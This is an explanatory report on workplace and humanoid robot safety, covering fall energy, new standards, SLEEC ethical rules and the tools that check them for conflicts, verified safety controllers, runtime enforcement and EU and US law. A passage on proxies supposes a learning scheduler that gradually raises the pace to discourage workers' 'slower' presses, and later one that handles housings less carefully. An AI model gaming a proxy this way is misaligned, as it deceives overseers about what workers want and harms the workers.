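Stopping is nearly always a safe fallback for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 530 joules in falling to the ground, which is more than 300 times the limit for contact with the chest. Not all of that energy would go into the person, but even a small fraction would far exceed that limit.

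ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft in June 2026, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots that a person steers by remote control.

One solution is for the robot to get into a position from which it can't fall far. Agility Robotics announced its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called its ability to work close to people a milestone for the industry. According to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), when the robot's sensors detect someone, it steps aside, stands still or sits down, depending on the situation. In the company's video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a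 corner.

The longer a robot takes to sit down, though, the more distance the separation formula requires. If sitting down took 2 seconds after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.4 metres before the robot was down, compared with 0.64 metres for the arm in the worked case. Someone who comes round a corner may already be closer than that. Standing still is quicker, but it is safe only as long as the balance controller keeps working.

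China has published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes their speed limit of 0.5 metres per second near people as both a safety red line and a recommended maximum, so it is unclear whether a controller has to enforce it. At that speed, the 60-kilogram robot has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, nearly five times the limit for the chest if its whole mass contributes to the impact. So a cap on walking speed can't replace limits on contact.

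Many of the other published requirements concern what a robot can do. For example, a humanoid has to walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on level ground without a load, and grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports that a new international standard for legged robots similarly tests how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests have some bearing on safety, since a robot that walks well should fall less often, but they don't show what happens to a person nearby when it does fall.

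In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. The gap is widest for integrators, because ISO's draft covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate second part on installing one in a workplace.

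## Ethical rules written so that a machine can follow them

A limit on force or distance applies throughout a shift, but some of what a worker can reasonably expect from a robot depends on what has just happened. If a worker asks a robot arm to slow down, for example, it shouldn't speed up a minute later. Engineers can write such expectations as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which state what a robot must do when something happens and list the exceptions.

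### From a principle to a rule

"Respect people's autonomy" doesn't tell a robot what to do. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process for turning such principles into rules. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The process works roughly like this:

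1. List what the robot can sense and do. This includes events, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot calling for help, and measures, which the robot can check at any time, such as whether the user is busy.
2. Choose the principles that matter for this robot, drawing on laws, standards, professional codes and the people it will affect.
3. Find a measurable stand-in for each principle. For autonomy, Calinescu and colleagues use whether the user assents to a call for help, which the robot can find out by asking.
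4. Write the rule and its exceptions. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

If a rule requires the robot to notice something it can't yet detect, the designers have to add that capability or change the rule. If no combination of capabilities and rules works, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot, which they count as a good outcome.

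In the example cell, a button marked "slower" could stand in for the worker's autonomy. The integrator adds an event called SlowRequest, triggered by each press, and writes a rule that the arm must not raise the pace for 15 minutes afterwards.

### The syntax, and which exception wins

Rules have this form, with optional parts in square brackets:

when event [and condition] then response [within time] [unless condition [then other response]]

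The response can also be a prohibition. "Not RaisePace within 15 minutes" means that the arm must not raise the pace at any point in the next 15 minutes.

A rule can have several exceptions, so the language needs an order for them. Calinescu and colleagues let the outermost exception whose condition is true decide, which in a simple chain is the last one. If that exception has no response of its own, the rule doesn't apply at all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use a different order, in which a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are true as well. The difference matters for a rule like this:

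when HousingReady then Deliver unless trayFull then Wait unless workerAway then Park

| Tray full? | Worker away? | Calinescu and colleagues | Troquard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deliver | Deliver |
| Yes | No | Wait | Wait |
| No | Yes | Park | Deliver |
| Yes | Yes | Park | Park |

In the third row, one robot parks its arm and the other delivers a housing when nobody is there to receive it. Both robots follow the same sentence, so anyone who agrees to a set of rules should also ask which order the software uses.

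### Two reasonable rules that conflict

Suppose the employer adds a rule about output to the one about the button:

- Rule A: when OutputBehind then RaisePace within 5 minutes
- Rule B: when SlowRequest then not RaisePace within 15 minutes

If the worker presses the button at 10:00 and output falls behind target at 10:04, rule A requires the arm to speed up by 10:09, but rule B forbids it until 10:15. More generally, if output falls behind t minutes after the worker presses the button, rule A requires the arm to speed up by minute t + 5, while rule B forbids it until minute 15. The rules therefore conflict when t is 10 or less. If output falls behind at minute 12, the arm can obey both rules by speeding up between minutes 15 and 17.

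An exception to rule A removes this conflict. It uses a new measure, recentSlowRequest, which is true for 15 minutes after each press:

when OutputBehind then RaisePace within 5 minutes unless recentSlowRequest then TellSupervisor

This puts the worker's request ahead of the production target for 15 minutes. If the arm would otherwise have sped up from 120 housings an hour to 150, the delay leaves the employer with 7.5 fewer housings.

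The employer could instead shorten the ban in rule B to 4 minutes. The arm could then wait for the ban to end and still meet its 5-minute deadline, so the target would take priority over the request, which would only postpone the increase. Both versions are logically sound, so logic alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Neither fix covers a request that comes second. Suppose output falls behind at 10:00 and the worker presses the button at 10:03, before the arm has sped up. Rule A still requires a faster pace by 10:05, and its exception doesn't help because the robot checks the condition when output falls behind, and there had been no request at that point. The arm could avoid the conflict by always speeding up immediately, before the worker has time to object, which is hardly what rule B was for. A better solution is a fallback, which the language writes as "otherwise":

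when OutputBehind then RaisePace within 5 minutes otherwise TellSupervisor unless recentSlowRequest then TellSupervisor

If a late request blocks the increase, the arm can now comply by telling the supervisor.

Calinescu and colleagues found a similar conflict in the care robot's rules. If a user falls and refuses help, and then a smoke alarm goes off, the ban on calling emergency support can also block the call about the fire. They suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute. That works if the robot calls promptly, but it also lets the robot call emergency support a minute after a conscious person has refused help.

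### Four faults and how software finds them

People can find a conflict between two rules by hand, but this is much harder with 30 rules and dozens of conditions. Feng, Townsend and colleagues built a tool that checks rules for conflicts and three other faults (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). It uses a satisfiability checker, a program that either finds a case that meets every logical condition in a list or proves that none exists. Here a case is a possible history of the robot, with the time of each event and the value of each measure.

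| Fault | Meaning | What the checker looks for | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot can't obey every rule | A situation that triggers a rule whose response is already blocked | It finds one |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would permit nothing new | A history that breaks this rule but obeys all the others | None exists |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something people want to prevent | A history that obeys every rule and includes the unwanted behaviour | It finds one |
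| Over-restrictiveness | The rules rule out something the robot should be able to do | A history that obeys every rule and includes the wanted behaviour | None exists |

For the original rules A and B, suppose the request comes at time 0, output falls behind at time t, and the arm speeds up at time p. Rule A requires t ≤ p ≤ t + 5. Rule B requires that p is not between 0 and 15. If t = 4, rule A requires p to be between 4 and 9, but rule B forbids all of those values. The checker searches for values of t for which no p satisfies both rules, and might report t = 4.

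The other faults are just as easy to produce in the cell. A second rule that forbids raising the pace for 10 minutes after a request would be redundant, because rule B already forbids it for 15. Rule B is over-restrictive if the worker feels better after 5 minutes and wants the old pace back, because it still forbids the arm to speed up.

The rules are insufficient too. A worker who presses "slower" presumably wants the arm to slow down, but rule B only stops it from speeding up. If someone lists "the worker asks for a slower pace and it stays the same" as unwanted, the checker will find a history in which this happens even though every rule holds. The integrator can then add a rule requiring the arm to slow down within a minute of each request.

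When the checker finds a case, the tool shows it as an example. When the checker proves that none exists, the tool traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the words responsible. The same kind of check on the care robot's rules showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because someone who can't respond can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues fixed this by applying the ban on calling without assent only when the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to detect whether someone is responsive.

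Feng and colleagues' method misses conflicts that arise only through a chain of later events. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what a set of rules requires is coNP-complete even without time limits, so some sets could take impractically long to check, although this wasn't a problem in the case studies. The most important limit of these checks is that people have to list the wanted and unwanted behaviours themselves. If nobody lists exhaustion as a concern, the checker won't report that the rules allow it.

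### The rules for an industrial cobot

One of Feng and colleagues' nine case studies was CSI-Cobot, a project on a mobile robot with an arm that could load and unload factory machines. Its 20 rules had eight exceptions. The tool found two redundancies and seven apparent gaps in about 25 seconds. The people who wrote the rules judged six of the gaps to be real and one spurious. They added seven rules to close the gaps, refined one rule and deleted another. The study did not test whether a robot obeyed the rules.

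The rules are public, in the Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)*. Among other things, the robot must stop if a person tells it to, and must also stop when someone comes within range unless that person re-enables it. It may exceed its safe speed only if both efficiency and risk are low. One rule goes beyond physical safety and forbids anyone to assign a person's task to the robot without that person's consent.

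The repairs made some of the rules more concrete. The original set included a vague instruction to "account for human randomness" while moving. One of the new rules requires the robot to stop when a person does something unpredictable.

One redundancy was a rule that appeared twice, "when RobotWorking then InformHuman". But the plain-language version in the Normative Requirements Repository lists two ways to inform people, by making the robot noticeable with lights or sounds and by making sure they understand what it is trying to do. Each of the duplicate rules was probably meant to cover one of these, and the translation into formal language gave both the same name. If so, deleting the duplicate lost the distinction between making the robot noticeable and making its intentions clear.

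The tool found no conflicts, but it could hardly have found any. A conflict occurs when one rule requires an event that another forbids. Only one of the original 20 rules forbids anything: it forbids assigning a human's task to the robot, and no other rule requires that.

The original rules do contradict each other if we consider what the words mean. After an accident, a working robot must stop. It must also inform people, and once it has done so, it must move if its route is clear. The checker treats "RobotStopAction" and "RobotMoving" as unrelated labels, so it can't detect the contradiction unless someone adds a rule that a robot can't do both at once.

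The repairs seem to have introduced a conflict that the checker could detect. A new rule forbids a working robot from continuing its task while a person is in range, but an older rule requires a moving robot to continue if the person in range has re-enabled it. A robot that is working and moving can't obey both rules when a person in range has re-enabled it. Designers should therefore rerun the checks after every repair.

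The results for all nine systems, which also included care robots and self-driving cars, are better evidence that the tool is useful. People had already reviewed all 233 rules by hand, yet the tool found 20 conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 real gaps. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on particular values of a few of the 20 to 33 measures, so reviewers could easily miss it.

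The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers built the case studies themselves. They had different people write the rules and develop the tool, which helps, but the rule writers also decided which gaps were real. No comparison group spent the same time looking for faults without the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) later compared the tool with an improved version. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all fixed problems faster with the improved version, but each used the two versions on different sets of rules.

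### A stand-in can fail too

The "slower" button is a proxy for autonomy, and it can fail. A worker who never presses it may be content, or may worry that a manager will see the log. An employer could also put the button out of reach and still comply with every rule.

One reply is that a robot has less incentive to game a proxy used in a rule than one used as an objective. A robot built to minimise the number of presses would benefit from anything that discourages workers from pressing, but it would have no such incentive if it only had to respond to each press.

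This is convincing for a robot that runs a fixed program, but less so for a scheduler that maximises output while obeying the rules. Each press reduces output, so the scheduler would do better if workers pressed less often. If it can learn from experience, it might find that many small increases in pace lead to fewer presses than one large increase. It would still be obeying the rules, but button presses would no longer be good evidence of what workers want.

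A better reply is that people can see the stand-in and argue about it. A worker who reads rule B can point out that it doesn't slow the arm down, which is much harder to notice from a weight of 0.8 in a configuration file. The criticism is therefore a good reason to keep revising the stand-ins, but not to prefer an objective that makes them harder to see.

### What counts as "distressed"?

Many ethical rules depend on vague words. In a well-known example, a care robot must open the curtains when asked. It must refuse if the user is undressed, but if the user is also highly distressed, it must open them anyway. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

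To judge distress, the robot measures the user's blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and takes age into account. It works out how well these readings fit each of a list of patterns, and each pattern has a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The final score is an average of the levels, weighted by how well each pattern fits:

score = sum of (level × fit) / sum of fits

The user counts as highly distressed when the score is above 0.6. If the readings fit a medium pattern to degree 0.65 and a high one to degree 0.35, the score is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.605, so the robot opens the curtains. If the degrees are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.59 and the curtains stay closed.

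The method makes a vague word precise enough to program, but someone still has to choose arbitrary cut-offs. People then disagree about patterns and cut-offs instead of the meaning of "distressed", which is easier to settle, though mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi treat a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and only a rate above 180 as fully high. Those ranges would suit someone exercising, but a rate of 150 is alarming in someone sitting still. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method on this one case and don't test it on people.

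Their treatment of "undressed" is more promising because the user decides what the word means. In their example, the user gives a top a value of 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and sets the threshold at 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. Workers could similarly decide what counts as an awkward reach or a rushed delivery.

A rule for a workplace robot is usually better without the word "distress". A robot that infers distress from a worker's heartbeat could violate the EU's ban on inferring emotions, so the rule can refer instead to a button that the worker presses, which requires no inference.

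### Who writes the rules?

The Normative Requirements Repository lists four authors for the CSI-Cobot rules, with backgrounds in computer science, psychology, law and engineering. It doesn't list anyone who works beside such a robot, which may help explain why the rules cover collisions at length but don't address rest or the pace of work.

Workers might also notice problems that neither the experts nor the checker would. Under the exception to rule A in the example cell, the arm tells the supervisor that output is behind when the worker has recently asked for a slower pace. An engineer might find this sensible, but a worker would probably see that it reports them for pressing the button. The arm could report that output is behind without giving the reason, but with only one worker at the cell, the supervisor could easily guess it.

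Defenders of SLEEC rules can fairly reply that the method can include workers. Calinescu and colleagues say that users should help write the rules, and the care robot's designers chose its tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The language is close enough to English that lawyers and psychologists have written rules in it, so there is little reason to think factory workers couldn't.

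But writing a rule doesn't ensure that it will stay in force. If the employer can later add "unless orderLate" to rule B without asking anyone, the worker will lose its protection in the next busy week. An agreement should therefore specify both the rules and who can change their exceptions.

Standards for ethical design can help a company decide whom to consult. The British standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, gives guidance on the ethical design and use of robots and treats ethical harms as risks to assess. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and turning that into requirements. A company could follow either standard and conclude that workers should have some influence over the pace, without deciding how long the arm must wait after a request. A SLEEC rule has to specify that time as a number, and software can then check whether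 the rule is compatible with the others. But a set of rules can pass every check even if nobody asked a worker about them, an omission that a process like IEEE 7000 is meant to prevent.

Even a company that consults everyone will miss some situations when it writes its rules, and Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is complete. The rules also have no effect until software applies them to a working robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses this step.

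## Checking a controller before and during work

An integrator who tells the worker in the example cell that its pace limit is "verified" could mean three things: that the worker can keep up 120 housings an hour without harm, that the scheduler stays within that limit in a mathematical model of the cell, or that the real cell behaves like the model, including a counter that registers every housing. Software is very good at checking a controller against a model, but it can't determine what the limit should be, and it can't show that the model resembles the workplace until someone collects data there.

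### Building a safety controller for a welding cell

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, worked from a real cell at a UK company, where an operator, a fixed robot arm and a spot welder process the same workpieces. A range finder and a light barrier already triggered an emergency stop if anyone approached the welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were running. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a safety controller that could also choose milder responses and then let the work resume. Their funding came from CSI-Cobot, the project whose SLEEC rules appeared in the previous section. Their method has five steps:

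1. **Model the cell.** They describe the operator, robot and welder as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A state records such things as where the operator is, what the arm is holding and what the range finder shows.
2. **List the critical events.** There are seven. Three are accidents: a hard collision, a touch, and an injury from welding sparks. The other four are situations that can lead to one, such as the operator and the arm using the workbench at the same time.
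3. **Write down the possible responses.** For each situation, the engineer specifies how to detect it, how to make it safe and how to go back to work. A program called YAP adds these responses to the model.
4. **Check the model.** A probabilistic model checker, PRISM, calculates how likely an outcome is across every path that the model allows, whereas a simulation would only sample some of them.
5. **Choose a controller.** Several responses are often possible in the same state, so the model allows many policies. PRISM searches for the one that scores best on quantities such as productivity or nuisance to the operator, and the engineer then checks the chosen one again.

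In one situation, the operator stands close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is on. When the range finder detects this, the controller stops the arm, switches off the welder and tells the operator to leave the area. Once the operator has left, the controller cancels the message, returns to normal mode and has the arm resume exchanging workpieces. This response scores 10 for disruption, 2 for nuisance and 1 for machine effort, so that the optimiser can compare it with others. Only the nuisance score reflects what the job is like for the operator.

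A typical property to check is

P > p [G ¬mishap]

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the property holds if the probability of never having an accident is greater than p. In the model, the range finder has a 5% chance of missing the operator, and an undetected hazard has a 20% chance of ending in an accident. If the controller handles every hazard it detects, the operator's approach ends in an accident 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time. For a single approach, the property therefore holds if p is 0.95 but fails if p is 0.999. No controller can meet the 0.999 threshold, because a controller can't respond to a hazard the sensor missed.

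### What the welding results show

Gleirscher and Calinescu added the critical events one at a time and generated controllers for each version of the model. Even the slowest search took less than a minute. They calculated the chance of reaching a safe state from a detected hazard without an accident. The table gives the worst and average results over all detected hazards for two of their three optimisation goals.

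| Critical events in the model | States | Goal: productivity (worst / average) | Goal: best use of the safety controller (worst / average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 930 | 0% / 88% | 95% / 98% |
| 3 | 1,088 | 0% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 7,675 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 21,281 | 0% / 71% | 100% / 100% |
| 6 | 21,965 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 7 | 21,670 | 0% / 72% | 100% / 100% |

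A worst case of 0% means that at least one detected hazard was certain to lead to an accident. This resembles the failures of incomplete objectives described earlier, because the productivity goal gave no weight to accidents. But the result is partly a product of the method, because the optimiser chose the operator's moves as well as the controller's and could make the operator act recklessly if that helped to finish the work.

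The 100% figures also need some care to interpret. The goal behind them rewards only the safety controller's own actions, which in effect assumes that the controller acts before the person does. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high score doesn't show how much of the safety is due to the controller. The calculation also covers only hazards that the controller has already sensed, so it leaves out the 5% that the range finder misses. The researchers used best guesses for the probabilities because they couldn't collect data from an industrial application.

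A verified policy must be translated into a program before it can run a robot. The researchers' stated next step was to do this for a digital twin, a virtual copy of the cell, and for a physical replica at the University of Sheffield. They point out that the translation would need to be verified too. *Man, machine and work in a digital twin setup* (2020) describes the appeal of a twin as a "forward run", in which the twin predicts the effect of each change to a production setting without risking money or injury. For the welding cell, a twin could include details that the model leaves out, such as operator positions more precise than the model's four locations. But the people in a twin are simulated as well, so it can't show how a real operator will react to repeated unnecessary stops.

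### Checking output and worker protection together

Gleirscher and Calinescu also list a query that looks for the most productive controller within limits on harm, though their experiment used other goals:

R{productivity} max=? [C] ∧ R{severity} ≤ s [C] ∧ R{risk} ≤ r [C]

R is an expected total, and C means "added up over the whole run". s and r are hard limits. Severity and risk here refer to accidents, but an engineer could limit pace in the same way.

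Divide an eight-hour shift in the example cell into 48 blocks of ten minutes. At 120 an hour, the arm delivers 20 housings per block. Suppose each block has a 10% chance of a stoppage that costs five housings, and the scheduler can make up for it by running the next block at 150 an hour. The employer wants an average of at least 950 housings a shift. The workers want less than a 1% chance of a long spell, meaning three fast blocks in a row. The joint property is

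R{housings} ≥ 950 [C ≤ 48] ∧ P < 0.01 [F ≤ 48 longspell]

where F ≤ 48 means "at some point in the 48 blocks".

| Scheduler | Expected housings | Chance of a long spell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never catches up | 936 | 0% | Too little output |
| Always catches up | 959.5 | 4.0% | Too many long spells |
| Catches up, but never for more than two blocks in a row | 959.3 | 0% | Meets both requirements |

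A long spell requires three stoppages in a row. The chance of that is only 0.1% for any particular three blocks, but such a run could start at 45 places in the shift. If catching up is limited to two blocks, the employer loses a fifth of a housing per shift. Both output and pace need to be checked, because the scheduler that always catches up would pass a check on output alone and the one that never does would pass a check on pace alone.

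The results depend on how likely a stoppage is. If the chance were 5% per block instead of 10%, the scheduler that always catches up would have about a 0.5% chance of a long spell, and it would pass. Counting stoppages for a week is usually enough to tell the two rates apart, because five shifts contain 240 blocks, with about 24 stoppages at the higher rate and 12 at the lower. Counting long spells directly would take much longer, because someone would have to observe about 300 shifts without seeing one to be 95% confident that their rate is below 1%.

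The shortcut relies on stoppages being independent, but they may not be, because a feeder that has jammed once may well jam again. Suppose a stoppage raises the chance of another in the next block to 40%, while the overall average stays at 10%. The probability of a long spell rises to about 35%, even though the daily totals look the same. The employer therefore needs a log with the time of each stoppage and delivery. The log has an advantage over the stress measurements described earlier because it doesn't need to include anything about the worker's body.

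### Enforcing rules while the robot works

An alternative to predicting everything in advance is runtime enforcement, in which software checks the situation as the robot works and changes what it does if necessary. SLEEC@run.time, described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* in April 2026, does this for SLEEC rules. It runs in a loop:

1. A monitor turns the robot's sensor data into the conditions that the rules use. For example, "the room is too warm" becomes true at 26°C.
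2. When a condition changes, an enforcer passes the new values to a model of the rules. The model is an abstract state machine, a mathematical description that a computer can also run. It works out what the rules now require.
3. An executor translates this requirement into tasks. The robot's own software carries them out ahead of anything it had planned.

Engineers analyse the same model that later runs, so nobody has to translate the rules again between checking and use. The executor's list of tasks could still contain mistakes.

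The researchers demonstrated the system on a care robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet at a rehabilitation centre. They tested nine rules with 750 random combinations of conditions. The software chose the expected response every time, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that, and passing data between programs took most of the rest. In further tests with invented rule sets, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the set's size. A set of 39 rules, comparable to the largest in the literature, took about 15 milliseconds.

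In the example cell, a 76-millisecond delay would hardly matter for a rule about pace, because deliveries are 30 seconds apart. It would matter for stopping the arm, because by the separation formula used earlier it would add about 20 centimetres to the distance the robot has to keep. Software like this therefore belongs alongside a safety controller and can't replace one.

The 750 tests show only that the software follows its rules, because a test program supplied the sensor readings and stood in for the robot's movements. The researchers also ran one rule on a real humanoid, but that prototype didn't yet handle time limits. A workplace robot would need them to obey a rule such as "don't raise the pace for 15 minutes."

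The rule they ran on the humanoid also shows how a robot can pass every test and still behave badly. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done that, it asks what they want to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The software uses Troquard and colleagues' order, so the exception for a physical problem applies only if the earlier ones are also true. If a patient stops early because of a sore knee, the robot first encourages them to continue, and this would pass the tests. The researchers chose this order to distinguish injury from lack of motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set, but a nurse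 might have objected to this rule.

People can replace the rules while the robot is running, so a worker's correction or a manager's exception for late orders could take effect mid-shift.

### Guarantees around a learned controller

Gleirscher and Calinescu listed the states of the welding cell, but nobody can do this for a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Engineers can instead put a simpler program around the network and verify that program. The safety shield described earlier does this for contact, and SLEEC@run.time can do it for rules because it works separately from the robot's decision-making, which may be learned.

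The outer program can guarantee a limit if it can measure the relevant quantity and always has a way to stay within the limit. Pace meets both conditions. Suppose a gate in the example cell releases a housing only if at least 30 seconds have passed since the last one. Then n deliveries take at least (n − 1) × 30 seconds, whatever the learned scheduler requests, so no hour can contain more than 121. This proof doesn't require understanding the network. The gate has to enforce a minimum gap between deliveries, because a cap on the number per ten minutes would have the same weakness as the cap per shift described earlier.

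A gate can only hold housings back, so it can't ensure that the cell finishes enough of them. If the outer program uses learned vision to find the worker's hands, its guarantee is only as reliable as the vision. A scheduler that can no longer gain by going faster might also reduce its own work in other ways, such as putting housings down less carefully and leaving the worker to straighten them.

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the control system of a machine whose behaviour evolves to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

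### From "verified" to "safe for workers"

The inference from a verified controller to a safe workplace needs four premises:

1. The controller meets its requirements in the model.
2. The real program and sensors behave as the model says.
3. The task and the people stay as the model describes them.
4. The requirements cover every serious harm.

Model checking supports premise 1, but a careless engineer can make the result worthless. A rule that the arm must stop whenever someone is near the welder is trivially true in a model where nobody ever goes there, and an arm that never moves also satisfies it. Gleirscher and Calinescu guard against both problems by checking that each hazard can occur in the model and that the cell can finish a production cycle.

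Sensor errors can make premise 2 false even if the model includes them. The welding model gives the range finder a fixed 5% chance of failure and treats each failure as independent. If welding smoke blinded the sensor, failures would cluster when the welder is most dangerous. An engineer could add smoke to the model, but would first have to anticipate the problem.

Premise 3 can be true on the first day and false a year later. The employer may switch to heavier housings or raise the rate. Workers also adapt to the controller. In the welding model, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell knowing that the machines are on. Combined with the sensor's 5% and the 20% chance of an accident, this gives one accident per thousand opportunities. A controller that resumes work smoothly makes entering less disruptive, so operators might do it more often. If they entered half the time, the accident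 rate would rise to one in 200 with the same verified controller. If a controller stops too often, people may look for a way to switch it off.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. All seven critical events in the welding cell concern contact, sparks or someone being in a dangerous place. The controller could handle each of them perfectly while the operator developed a bad shoulder from loading workpieces. SLEEC@run.time depends on a similar assumption. It treats the robot's behaviour as ethical when no rule is triggered, provided that the rules are complete. Under the EU's machinery law, if a national authority finds that a machine complies with the requirements but still endangers people, the authority must make the company responsible remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it.

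No method of checking satisfies all four premises, but a controller verified against seven hazards is better than an unverified one as long as the other checks continue. It is no longer better if an employer skips the ergonomic assessment because the controller has been verified, or answers a worker's complaint about pace by saying that the system has passed.

### Who has to check what in the EU

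EU law divides the checking between the manufacturer, the employer and, in some cases, an independent body. These were the dates in December 2026:

| Who | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Assess risks to workers, and inform, consult and train them | Already in force |
| Employer and AI supplier | Take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use | Already in force |
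| Manufacturer | Assess the machine's risks and design it to reduce them | In force under the old Machinery Directive; under the new Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| Independent body | Assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning | 20 January 2027 |
| Employer | Tell workers before using a high-risk AI system for managing staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Manufacturer | Meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines, once the Commission has added them to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

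Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so an employer who assembles a robot cell can have the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and, if the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, the hazards that this could foreseeably create.

The requirement that comes closest to addressing pace is about ergonomics. Manufacturers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". An arm that delivers a housing every 20 seconds, whether or not the worker is ready, seems a clear example of such a rate, unlike an arm that waits for the worker to press a button. Manufacturers must consider this principle, but it doesn't ban such rates, and it applies to the conditions of use that the manufacturer intends.

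If the employer later raises the rate from 120 to 180, the manufacturer's assessment may never be reopened. Under the Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if it is unforeseen, creates or increases a risk, and requires new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A rate increase that tires the worker requires none of these. The employer must still assess risks, so in practice the worker's protection depends on whether anyone repeats the employer's assessment when the rate changes.

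Technical standards may make the ergonomic principles more specific. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the requirement that the standards requested for the new Regulation address psychological stress and cognitive workload.

Machine learning faces stricter rules when it performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess six categories, including self-evolving safety components. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. This data serves solely to prove compliance to the authorities, so a worker who thinks a robot arm came too close can't rely on this rule to see the record.

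*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machines in July 2026. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that this should spare manufacturers from having to do two separate assessments. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

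The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The new law requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. That list does not include the article on informing workers. For a learned safety function inside a robot, workers may therefore have to rely on the older, general duty to inform and consult them.

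Systems for managing staff are a separate category. The high-risk rules for employment, among other fields, start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A scheduler could fall into this category if it tracked each worker's speed and allocated work accordingly, but probably not if it sent everyone a housing every 20 seconds. The employer would have to tell workers about a scheduler that did fall into the category.

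That scheduler probably wouldn't count as a safety component either. The July law excludes AI used only for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless a failure or malfunction would endanger someone. But a scheduler that exhausts the worker at 180 an hour hasn't malfunctioned, because it is doing what the employer asked.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent assessment that industrial robots must pass before sale. Federal law places the main duty on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on machine guarding apply to them. The American edition of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but ignoring it may make it harder for a company to argue that it didn't recognise a hazard.

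These duties apply more readily to collisions than to gradual strain such as a sore shoulder, and no federal standard covers repetitive work. Employers also have no general federal duty to tell workers how software sets their pace. The state quota laws require some disclosure in warehouses, but factory workers would usually have to get the same information through a union contract or from a willing employer.
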